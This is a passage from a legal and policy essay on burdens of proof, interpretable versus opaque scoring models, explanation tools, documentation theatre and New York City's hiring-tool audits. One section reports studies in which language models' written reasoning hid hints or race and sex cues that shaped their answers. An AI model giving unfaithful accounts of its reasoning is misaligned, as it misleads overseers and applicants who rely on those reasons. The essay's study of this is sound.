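| No measurement | 0 | 150 (30%) | 450 (90%) | 450 (90%) | 1,800 (90%) |
| Documents only | 50 | 225 (35%) | 250 (40%) | 475 (85%) | 1,750 (85%) |
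| Opaque, tested and corrected | 300 | 425 (25%) | 425 (25%) | 425 (25%) | 800 (25%) |
| Interpretable | 400 | 475 (15%) | 475 (15%) | 475 (15%) | 700 (15%) |

Without a presumption, the group does best if it measures nothing. Documents slightly increase its chance of losing because the other side can quote them.

If documents can rebut a presumption, the group spends $50,000 on them, bringing its total cost to $250,000. The presumption has changed the company's behaviour without changing the model or any applicant's result.

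If only test results or a readable model can rebut the presumption, documents are almost useless. Testing and correcting the opaque model is then cheapest, at $425,000. The interpretable model gives the group the best chance in court but costs $50,000 more in total. If the chance of a challenge is 20% instead of 5%, the interpretable model is cheapest, at $700,000.

#### How often somebody asks

Under the stricter rule, the group's cheapest choice is to measure nothing if the chance of a challenge is below about 4.6%, to test and correct the opaque model if it is between 4.6% and 10%, and to build the interpretable model if it is above 10%. With no presumption, measuring nothing remains cheapest until the chance reaches about 27%.

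Even a weak rule can lead developers to the interpretable model if a challenge is likely enough. If documents rebut the presumption, they are the cheapest choice when the chance of a challenge is between 1% and 14%. Above 14%, the interpretable model is cheaper, because the group still has a 40% chance of losing a challenge with documents.

This would not be true if judges found documents as convincing as a readable model. Both choices would then carry a 15% chance of losing, and documents would always be $350,000 cheaper. Similarly, if test results were as convincing as a readable model, the group would never have a legal reason to pay the extra $100,000 for interpretability. More frequent challenges therefore lead to interpretable models only if a court gives the company some credit for being able to explain its decisions.

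A government that wants to deter more discrimination can increase the number of challenges or accept weaker proof. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) treats these as partial substitutes with different drawbacks. More challenges cost money, while accepting weaker proof leads courts to penalise more harmless conduct.

In one of his illustrations, inspectors catch 40% of harmful acts and 10% of harmless ones. Increasing the number of inspectors by 10% raises these figures to 44% and 11%. Courts can get the same increase in deterrence by accepting weaker evidence, but the additional defendants who lose will be those against whom the evidence is weakest, so more of them will have done nothing wrong. By this reasoning, if the EEOC brings fewer cases and a state makes up for it with a stronger presumption, more employers with harmless models will lose.

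Raising damages has a similar effect to raising the number of challenges. In the hotel example, a 10% chance of losing $20 million has the same expected loss as a 20% chance of losing $10 million. Kaplow argues that a legal system can keep deterrence constant by raising penalties and requiring stronger evidence, and that this would discourage harmless conduct less and require no extra inspectors.

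#### What the example leaves out

In the table, every choice carries the same chance of a challenge, but a company that measures nothing may be harder to sue. If not measuring cuts that chance from 5% to 2.5%, the cost of not measuring under the stricter rule falls from $450,000 to $225,000, and it is again the cheapest choice. A presumption that applies only after the claimant has proved a disparity would have this problem, because she may never get the figures she needs to prove it.

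The interpretable model in the table might also treat groups unfairly. Like Northside, the hotel group could have a model that everyone understands but whose effects nobody has measured. The company would still satisfy the stricter rule, which accepts either a readable model or test results.

The hotel group could also stop using a model and let managers decide, an option the table omits. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that managers may not know their own reasons, and that people often invent an explanation afterwards without realising it. If a presumption penalises opaque software but not opaque managers, some companies may replace the software with managers, whose decisions would be even harder for applicants to test.

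Settlements could change the figures too. Hay and Spier note that a defendant with the burden of proof will pay to settle even a weak claim to avoid the cost of proving its case. This gives people a reason to bring weak claims, so a stronger presumption might raise the chance of a challenge. In the example, that would make the interpretable model more attractive, but companies that had done nothing wrong would pay part of the cost.

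The most important omission may be scale. A vendor that sells the same interpretable model to 100 companies like the hotel group can split the $400,000 design cost among them, at $4,000 each. With no presumption and a 5% chance of a challenge, each customer's total cost would be $4,000 + $75,000 = $79,000, compared with $150,000 for the opaque model that nobody has measured. On these figures, vendors should already be selling interpretable models without legal pressure.

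But the table includes only design and legal costs. If a readable model leads to slightly worse hires, every customer bears that loss every year, and the vendor can't spread it across customers as it does the design cost. In this example, a loss of more than $71,000 per customer would make the opaque model cheaper again.

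## Choosing an interpretable model

Consumer credit is the best place in American law to see whether a legal duty keeps models readable. Lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons since the 1970s, whereas employers have no general duty to tell rejected applicants anything. The lenders' duty long predates the use of neural networks to approve loans, and for decades most lenders scored applicants with points tables called scorecards.

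### How a lender finds its reasons

Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must use an adverse action notice to state its principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, accepts two ways of picking reasons from a scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, or with the average for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below that average.

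Suppose the pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 150.

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 50 | 60 | 10 | 80 | 30 |
| Card balances | 30 | 55 | 25 | 58 | 28 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 55 | 15 | 52 | 12 |
| Time at current address | 30 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 150 | 201 | 51 | 220 | 70 |

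If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces card balances and length of credit history, and the second produces late payments and card balances. The commentary allows either method, so even a fully readable scorecard has no single correct list of reasons. But anyone with the scorecard can check the arithmetic, and the lender can calculate exactly how many points the applicant would gain by paying down her cards.

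Under the commentary, the lender must give reasons that accurately identify the factors it scored, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. If the age of her car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if nobody can see how it relates to repaying a loan.

A complex model has no column of points to compare, so the lender needs a post-hoc method to explain a decision. A common one, based on Shapley values, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. Suppose a typical applicant has a 10% estimated risk of default. High card balances alone would raise it to 12%, and so would a short credit history alone, but together they raise it to 20%. Balances add 2 percentage points if they come first and 8 if they come second, so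 their share is 5, and the credit history gets the other 5. The shares add up to the full increase, but the applicant can't see from them that most of it came from the combination. With hundreds of inputs, the software often has to estimate the averages, and someone must then describe the inputs in words the applicant can understand.

#### Guidance that the consumer bureau withdrew

When the CFPB issued *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) on lenders' use of complex algorithms, it said that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague reason by claiming that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). The law firm Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022) notes that even a model's developers may not fully understand its outputs. Under the circular, a lender with such a model has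 to find a reliable way to identify the reasons or stop using the model for credit decisions.

A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the checklist of common reasons on the bureau's sample form. Lenders break the law if they tick the closest reason when it isn't accurate, according to National Law Review. For example, a lender that refused someone because its model counted where she shops against her couldn't tick "insufficient income".

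The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty remains because it comes from the statute and Regulation B, and the commentary still requires accurate reasons from any credit scoring system. A lender that can't identify the reasons for its model's decisions still breaks the rule, as it would have in 2022, although the bureau may be less likely to take action. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new circular from May 2026 that restates the duty, but nobody else appears to have reported one.

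### A duty to give reasons is not a burden of proof

The notice duty applies to every refusal, whether or not the lender's model treats groups differently. An applicant can sue over an inaccurate notice without alleging discrimination. If she does allege discrimination, the lender doesn't have to prove that it treated her fairly just because its notice was inaccurate, nor can it excuse a disparity by showing that the notice was flawless.

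In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies that make lending unfair (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). A lender that denied someone credit because of her rent payments could accurately write "rental history" on the denial notice. Neither she nor a judge would learn from the notice whether using rent records excludes more Black applicants than white ones.

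Until July 2026, lenders had to comply with both this duty and the effects test in Regulation B, and it is hard to say which did more to keep them using readable models. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study with the non-profit research centre FinRegLab, report that many lenders hesitated to adopt machine learning, or adopted it in forms that limited its value, because they weren't sure they could trust the models and comply with the law. Some developers started from the explanations they would need and built readable models, or constrained complex ones so that, for instance, an extra missed payment could never improve a score. But the lenders were worried about three sets of rules at once: adverse action notices, disparate impact, and bank supervisors' requirements for managing the risk of faulty models.

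The notice duty was probably more important than the effects test. In the hotel group's example, a readable model became worth buying only when a legal challenge was fairly likely. A lender must give reasons every time it refuses somebody, so it needs them whether or not a challenge is likely. Employment law offers a rough comparison. Employers have had the burden of persuasion on business necessity since 1991 but have no similar duty to give reasons, and many use screening software they can't explain. The comparison is imperfect because bank examiners review lenders' models while nobody routinely reviews employers', and because scorecards became standard when computers could do little else.

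The repeal of the effects test may provide better evidence. If lenders that issue credit cards and car loans keep their readable models over the next few years, the test was probably not why they avoided opaque ones. But their behavior will be hard to interpret, because cautious lenders may act as if the test still applied until courts decide the lawsuits over its repeal.

The duty to give applicants the reasons for a refusal has never required lenders to use an interpretable model, whatever its past influence. A lender complies if it can accurately identify the factors behind each refusal, and as post-hoc explanation tools improve, it can do this with more complicated models.

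### What a readable model costs in accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against relying on post-hoc explanations in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. If the explanation matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a person who receives one can't tell whether it is wrong in her case.

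Rudin also denied that readable models are usually less accurate when the data is a table of meaningful inputs, such as income and past defaults. Her main example was a rule for predicting whether defendants in Florida would be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can draw on more than 130 factors. If an employer used this rule to reject applicants, anyone who read it could see that the employer was treating men and women differently.

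Her general argument resembles the one for less discriminatory alternatives. If many different models predict about equally well, one of them is likely to be simple. She proposed that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. Courts applying this rule would have to decide who must prove that such an interpretable model exists, and a rejected applicant would struggle to prove it without the data.

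Later tests on ordinary tabular data have mostly supported Rudin. In a study published in 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven standard machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They trained 68,500 models in all and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. A generalised additive model is essentially a scorecard with finer steps. It draws a curve for each input, showing how many points each value earns, and adds up the points.

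Opaque models keep improving. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, beat well-tuned boosted trees on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Many employers' hiring records are about that size. In credit, FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, also from 2025, found that a machine-learning model using credit reports and bank-account data predicted repayment best, overall and in every subgroup. That model also approved the most people at most levels of risk. The machine-learning model limited to credit reports generally came second. The credit results favour machine learning over older methods, but they don't show that opaque models are better, since machine learning can also build interpretable additive models.

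A small loss of accuracy costs a large company more than a small one. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 loans a year and loses $5,000 on each default. If a readable model raises the default rate from 3.0% to 3.1%, the lender has 100 more defaults and loses another $500,000 a year. A lender that makes 1,000 loans would lose only another $5,000. The larger lender could pay for a lot of legal advice about its opaque model and still save money by keeping it.

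### Whether simple models treat groups more equally

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simplifying a model can work against disadvantaged groups. A readable model may therefore be less fair, even though people who want one often hope it will be fairer because anyone can inspect it for bias.

They assume that an applicant's true merit depends on her characteristics, not on her group. One group is disadvantaged, meaning that fewer of its members have the characteristics that go with high merit. A model is simple if it sorts people into categories using only some of their characteristics and gives everyone in a category its average score. Short decision trees and models with only a few inputs work this way.

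Suppose 90 loan applicants have a late payment on file, 30 from group A and 60 from the disadvantaged group D.

| | Group A | Group D | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With savings | 15 | 20 | 80% |
| Without savings | 15 | 40 | 60% |

A simple model that ignores savings gives all 90 people the same score, 68%. If the lender has money for 20 loans and picks borrowers at random, about 13 loans go to group D, and 68% of the borrowers repay. Lending instead to the 20 people in group D who have savings would give group D all 20 loans and raise the repayment rate to 80%. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under their assumptions, for any simple model there is a more complex one that is at least as good on accuracy and equality at every approval rate, and better on both at some approval rate.

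Their second result is that ignoring savings gives a lender that cares only about repayment a reason to prefer group A. If the lender can see savings, it learns nothing more from an applicant's group. If it ignores savings, group membership helps predict repayment, because 70% of the 30 people from group A repay on average, compared with 67% of the 60 from group D.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records early in hiring. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications before and after such laws took effect in New Jersey and New York City. White applicants' advantage in callbacks at the affected employers grew from 7% to 43%. One interpretation is that employers who couldn't see criminal records used race to guess who had one.

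These results are weaker evidence against points tables than they first appear, because the better model in the loan example picks people partly for belonging to group D. Fair-lending law generally forbids that if the groups are races or sexes, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that their improved models may use group membership. If the lender adds savings to the model but leaves out group, the 20 loans go to people drawn from the 35 with savings. Group D then gets about 11 loans, fewer than the 13 it got under the simple model. The theorem shows that a better complex model exists, but the complex model a lender could legally build may be less equal than the simple one it replaces.

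The second result also depends on the decision-maker knowing people's groups. Agan and Starr's employers could guess race from names, but a points table can't use race unless somebody includes it or a close proxy. The definition of simplicity also doesn't cover every scorecard. It excludes tables that put people with different characteristics in one category, such as a table that gives six points to several different combinations of experience and licences. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that simplification is only one route to interpretability.

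#### Audits of complex models

Blattner and colleagues, whose credit study favoured auditing complex models over requiring simple ones, state a condition for when auditing is better. A regulator and a lender want somewhat different models. The regulator should allow a complex model and audit it if

part of their disagreement that the audit misses < part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple formula misses

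If a regulator and a developer disagree about only one input, such as how heavily to penalise late payments, the regulator can check that input and leave the rest of the model alone. The regulator should require a scorecard if they disagree about hundreds of inputs and its ideal model is already close to a scorecard.

In the test, the regulator summarised the lender's model by fitting a linear formula with five inputs to its scores, then required the formula's weights to match those from the regulator's own ideal model. A general audit used the five inputs that best predicted repayment, and a targeted audit used the five that best predicted whether an applicant belonged to a minority. In one audit, the requirement cut the weight on an applicant's share of accounts with a past late payment from 0.256 to 0.143.

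| Model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average scores (points) | Squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's complex model, no rules | 4.55 | 10.13 | 0.093 |
| Lender's five-input formula | 1.79 | 6.20 | 0.110 |
| Complex model, general audit | 0.87 | 4.56 | 0.103 |
| Complex model, targeted audit | 0.04 | 3.98 | 0.103 |
| Regulator's own five-input formula | 1.00 | 3.48 | 0.114 |

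Simple models do better in these figures than in the study's introduction, which implies that the lender's simple formula leaves an approval gap of 3.5 points rather than 1.79. The regulator's preferred simple formula leaves a gap of 1.00, only slightly more than the general audit does, and has the smallest gap in average scores of the five. The gap in scores may matter to borrowers because lenders also use scores to set interest rates.

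The complex models' clearest advantage is accuracy. The lender's simple formula has an error about 18% higher than that of its unrestricted model, and the audited models fall in between. An additive model with 30 inputs would be a fairer test of how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable than a linear formula with five inputs chosen from 518.

For the targeted audit, Blattner and colleagues inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses. They assume that the regulator knows its own ideal model, and that the lender only wants accurate predictions and hasn't built its model to fool the audit.

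### Whether explanation tools find the right reasons

A lender that keeps a complex model depends on a tool to explain it, and these tools vary greatly in quality. Blattner and Spiess tested products from seven companies and several open-source tools on the same credit models. The models ranged from logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs, and the data came from American credit reports between 2009 and 2017.

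The researchers tested the explanation tools indirectly, because nobody knows the true reasons for a complex model's decisions. They checked whether other applicants who resembled a refused applicant on the inputs a tool had named were also likely to be refused. They also changed those inputs in the applicant's favour and measured how far her predicted risk of default fell. For comparison, they changed random inputs and inputs closely correlated with the named ones.

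Some tools passed both tests, even on the complex models. Others did no better than the correlated inputs or even the random ones. A lender using one of the worst tools could send thousands of notices whose specific reasons were no better than reasons picked at random. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models, so the choice of tool matters more for a lender that uses a complex model.

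Good tools mostly agreed. When they disagreed about complex models, it was often because the model treated mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late as separate inputs. One tool might identify the 30-day input and another the 60-day input, and grouping them as "mortgage delinquency" removed much of the disagreement. An applicant would probably be satisfied with the broader phrase, although it wouldn't tell her which late payment counted against her.

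The tools could also find inputs associated with disparities between groups, but when companies recommended dropping the few that contributed most, doing so made the models much less accurate and not significantly fairer. Automated searches for fairer models worked better.

Blattner and Spiess couldn't test how well lenders turn a tool's output into the phrases on a notice, because the credit bureau had hidden the names of some inputs. They also didn't compare the tools with inherently readable models. But their results count against part of Rudin's objection, since a tested tool can identify inputs that matter. The results also support her worry that a person who receives an explanation can't tell a good one from a bad one.

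### When a language model gives its reasons

Some employers now use a large language model to read each CV, recommend whether to interview the applicant, and write a sentence or two explaining why. If such a system had assessed the rejected warehouse applicant, the recruiter could have told her that she lacked "demonstrated leadership of large teams", which sounds much more like an explanation than a score of 41 does.

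Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* that disparate-impact law can apply directly when a language model decides who gets an interview. They also show that the common check of whether a model performs equally well for different groups can miss that employers using its output would select fewer Black and Hispanic candidates.

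The written reason is harder to assess. A language model produces its explanation like any other text, by predicting plausible words, so the explanation may not describe the calculation behind the recommendation. Asking for the reasons before the recommendation helps only partly, because other features of the CV can still influence both.

To test whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer, researchers change something that shouldn't affect the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models began to favour A on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to questions for models that reason in writing before they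 respond. When the models used a hint, the written reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks ran the test most relevant to employers. They gave several leading models CVs that differed only in names and other signs of race and sex, along with realistic details such as a description of the company and an instruction to be highly selective. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates, and the models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or sex played a part. Other studies of hiring models have found bias in the opposite direction. Title VII also protects men and white applicants, so bias in either direction would be a legal problem for the employer.

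Companies have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, and newer models' explanations of their decisions may be more or less accurate. An employer can find out only by testing the model and instructions it uses. If an employer runs 1,000 CVs twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, the model might recommend 300 with the man's name and 260 with the woman's. It would then have rejected at least 40 CVs under a woman's name that it recommended under a man's. If the model wrote that those women lacked leadership experience, that can't be the whole explanation, because the men's CVs listed the same experience. The employer would need to repeat the runs, since a language model can give different answers to the same CV by chance.

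A false stated reason therefore helps the applicant more than a plausible one helps the employer. If the model wrote that she has no forklift licence and her CV lists one, she has found a clear mistake. An employer whose model gave a vague but sensible reason still hasn't shown what caused the rejection.

Courts may accept reasons written by a language model too easily. In a case about intentional discrimination, a bare score may be too vague to count as the employer's reason, but a language model can easily generate a specific reason for every rejected applicant. To show that the reason is a pretext, the applicant would need access to the model or many test applications. A lender would have a weaker defense, because Regulation B requires the reasons in an adverse action notice to be accurate, and fluent writing is not evidence of accuracy.

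An employer can get more reliable reasons by using the language model only to record facts from each CV, such as years of experience, licences and employment gaps, and letting a points table like Northside's make the decision. A recruiter could then explain a rejection from the candidate's points and check the recorded facts against the CV. The language model might still misread some groups' CVs more often than others', but the employer could measure that by comparing error rates across groups.

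## Producing documents instead of changing the model

A company that fears losing a lawsuit over its model can improve its paperwork instead of changing the model. In the hotel group's cost example, this was the cheapest response to a presumption that documents could rebut. The paperwork might be a fairness policy, a vendor's certificate, an impact assessment or a memo explaining why a disparity is justified. Some of these documents affect which model a company uses, but others are documentation theatre, which satisfies a court or regulator without affecting the model or its outcomes.

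### How to recognise theatre

Two questions help to tell useful records from theatre. Could the document have come out differently, and would anything have changed if it had?

Suppose 30% of the hiring models on the market have a serious, unjustified disparity. One consultancy certifies 98% of the fair models and 95% of the unfair ones. Its certificate lowers the probability that a model is unfair from 30% to about 29%, so a buyer learns almost nothing from it. A stricter consultancy certifies 90% of the fair models and 20% of the unfair ones, and its certificate lowers the probability to about 9%.

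Even the stricter test is only for show if nobody acts on a bad result. If the supermarket chain won't launch a model with a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 until an executive has approved it in writing, a ratio of 0.70 at least delays the launch. If nobody reads the report, it has no more effect on applicants than a bought certificate. It may still matter years later if a claimant's lawyer obtains it, so the second question has to cover readers outside the company too.

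### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law from the 1960s onwards. Title VII banned discrimination but gave little detail on how to comply, so employers created visible signs of compliance, such as written policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Edelman called these symbolic structures because they demonstrated a commitment to the law whether or not they changed who got hired or promoted. Personnel managers and lawyers spread them between companies, and judges eventually came to see them as marks of a fair employer. In her account, the companies regulated by the law thereby helped decide what it required.

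Edelman and four colleagues tested this theory in 2011 on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They looked for cases of deference, in which a judge inferred that the employer had not discriminated because it had a policy or procedure, without examining whether the policy or procedure worked. Deference increased significantly over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little clout, and when the judge had to rule on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly. The sample long predates the use of neural networks to screen CVs. But the workings of an opaque model are also hard to observe, so a judge may be tempted to rely on the vendor's fairness policy.

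The Supreme Court has also given policies legal weight. In two 1998 cases, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, it created a defence to some claims of harassment by supervisors. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the worker unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided for prevention or correction. A policy with a complaints procedure is useful evidence of reasonable care. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the Court mentioned the company's announced policy against sex discrimination when it explained why the women suing had not shown a common practice of discrimination.

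Some of these structures do change outcomes. A 2006 study by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly examined 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Giving responsibility to a committee or dedicated staff was the most effective way to increase the share of women and Black people in management, while diversity training and diversity evaluations for managers were the least effective. The effect of a fairness policy for a model may similarly depend on whether someone is responsible for acting on it.

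### What lenders' fairness teams do

Banks have had people in that job for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how American lenders test their models for discrimination. They did not reach smaller lenders or state regulators, and some participants may have presented their own work favourably. They did the interviews before the CFPB deleted the effects test from Regulation B, so the study describes lenders that still expected regulators to ask about disparate impact.

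Every participant who worked at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated fair-lending unit, and nearly all said they were expected to test models for discrimination. Lenders typically start by ranking models by risk, with those that approve loans or set prices at the top. They then check a model's inputs for protected characteristics, close proxies, and anything with no intuitive connection to repaying a loan. A former regulator described lenders sorting inputs into red, yellow and green lists. Lenders also test the riskiest models for disparate impact. Outside mortgages, they generally don't record race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses, using a method the CFPB described in 2014.

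The input review is the part of this process that comes closest to examining the reasons for a model's decisions, but a lender can review a list of inputs without understanding how the model combines them.

#### Examiners matter more than lawsuits

The people interviewed said they did this work mainly because of bank examiners. Financial regulators can inspect a lender routinely, without a complaint or suspicion of wrongdoing, whereas the EEOC mostly waits for workers to complain. One bank lawyer said the bank worried more about regulators than about litigation "because we go through fair lending exams all the time". The lawyer said the bank searched for less discriminatory models, and documented the searches, mostly to avoid an unpleasant exam. A participant who knew the insurance industry had not seen regular bias testing there and thought insurers would do it only if required to.

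This counts against the idea that burdens of proof drive companies' behaviour, because they affect companies through lawsuits. In the hotel example, the group's best choice depended heavily on the chance of a challenge, which was only 5% or 20%. For a large lender, the chance that an examiner will ask to see its tests is close to 100%.

Examiners' habits also limited what lenders tested. One engineer said that testing mostly covered race and sex because firms believed this was enough to satisfy regulators, although the law also protects other groups.

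#### Searches that stop early

When a lender finds a disparity, it usually looks for a less discriminatory model by removing one input at a time and retraining. This can miss a disparity that two inputs produce together, as the supermarket's overlapping inputs showed. Several participants thought the method no longer worked on complex models, but a former regulator said companies generally did nothing beyond it.

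If the search finds an alternative, the company's business side decides whether to use it. Executives can overrule the fair-lending team and accept the legal risk, and many participants said their firms would tolerate almost no loss of accuracy. One vendor had heard modellers object to a change of 0.000001 in the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one. A change that small puts one more pair in a million in the wrong order. Another participant asked why a lender that lets a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it couldn't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. The two losses differ somewhat, since the lender would be choosing the loss that reduces a disparity, while it only tolerates the other until it retrains the model. Still, it is hard to see why a lender that tolerates a 5% loss would reject a fairer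 model over a one-in-a-million difference.

Many lenders also keep data on race from the people who build the models, because they fear that using it during development would itself be disparate treatment. As a result, modellers often can't see the disparity that the testing team sees. One engineer said that modellers whose model failed were told to change it but weren't shown the analysis, so they didn't know how. Another institution gave its modellers a tool that estimates bias, but limited how often they could run it, in case 150 attempts revealed demographic information indirectly. Such a limit could end a search well before Hays and colleagues' stopping rule would.

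This separation may give lenders a small reason to prefer simpler models. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that explaining a model to another team well enough for them to test it takes a lot of time, and a scorecard is quicker to explain than a neural network. However, the participants who complained about the separation mostly wanted to remove it, and some firms had begun to let modelling teams do the testing.

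#### The business-justification memo

A lender that wants to launch a model despite a disparity often prepares a memo for regulators. The memo describes the model, its inputs, its performance and its test results. It also lists any viable alternatives and the lender's reasons for rejecting them.

Such a memo could reach a different conclusion if the lender genuinely searched for alternatives. But a lender that accepts no loss of accuracy and removes inputs one at a time can be fairly sure in advance that the memo will report no viable alternative. Some firms justified disparities by projecting lost profits or by saying that other lenders did the same. One lawyer's bank often didn't run statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change. An engineer who had been a regulator said that many institutions wanted "a credible performance"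 of a search to show the regulator.

Other lenders searched much harder for fairer models. A few participants described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. One engineer's firm used generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other, and found them far more effective than removing inputs. The regulators' guidance allowed both approaches because they had never said exactly how to search or how much accuracy a lender should give up.

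The study relied on 35 interviews, not a survey, so it can't show how common each kind is. It also didn't measure whether gaps in approval rates narrowed. It is good evidence that routine inspection led large lenders to set up teams and tests, and that some of those teams changed the models.

It also suggests that this work could shrink quickly. Before the CFPB changed Regulation B, it announced in a memo that it would not pursue bias assessments based solely on statistical evidence. If lenders tested mainly because of examiners, they may test less even for mortgages, where borrowers can still sue over disparate impact.

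### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to get employers to test their hiring tools without the city carrying out routine inspections. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to have it independently audited every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool. The audit reports selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Nobody has to explain how the model works, although the notice to candidates must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

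The law also sets no minimum result. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men complies by publishing that fact, although the publication could help someone sue under Title VII.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

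#### Why a missing notice proves so little

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. These figures therefore can't show that about 95% of employers broke the law.

Suppose the supermarket chain and a rival buy the same network to score applicants. The chain weights the score at 50%, an interview at 30% and references at 20%, so the law applies. The rival weights the score and the interview at 40% each and references at 20%, so it doesn't. Each company decides for itself whether the law applies to it, and an outsider can't see the weights.

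If the students found no notice, the employer might not use such a tool, might not have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It might be waiting for an auditor, have sent the notice by email, or have posted the documents somewhere the students didn't look. It might also have an audit that its lawyers advised it not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

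Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Readers can't infer a bad audit from an employer's silence, because the employer may have no results to publish, as in Dye's model of disclosure.

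#### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits, found in 44 reports by November 2024. Just over half (53%) included at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers don't publish only flattering results. The earlier study found only nine such ratios among 386, but it counted individual ratios, whereas the 53% counts audits, each of which can contain many ratios.

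A few audits were very unlikely to produce an unfavorable result. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too little real data, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. Another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool on any of them.

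Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants. Suppose an audit covers 200 women, of whom the tool selected 80 (40%), and men's selection rate is 45%. The ratio is 0.89. But the tool also assessed 100 people of unknown sex. If they were all women, women's true selection rate could be anywhere between

80/(200 + 100) ≈ 27% and (80 + 100)/(200 + 100) = 60%

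and the ratio anywhere between 0.59 and 1.33. Using this calculation, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the reported ratios could really have been below 0.8. The assumption that all the missing people belong to one group is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

For tools that produce scores, the audit reports the share of each group scoring above the median, which may not be the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 140 of them are men, the selection rate is 6% for women and 14% for men, a ratio of 0.43.

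#### Enforcement since 2023

The city relied on complaints, which applicants could rarely make because they didn't know a tool had assessed them. In an audit published in December 2025, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement up to June 2025 "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The city had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's newsletter (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

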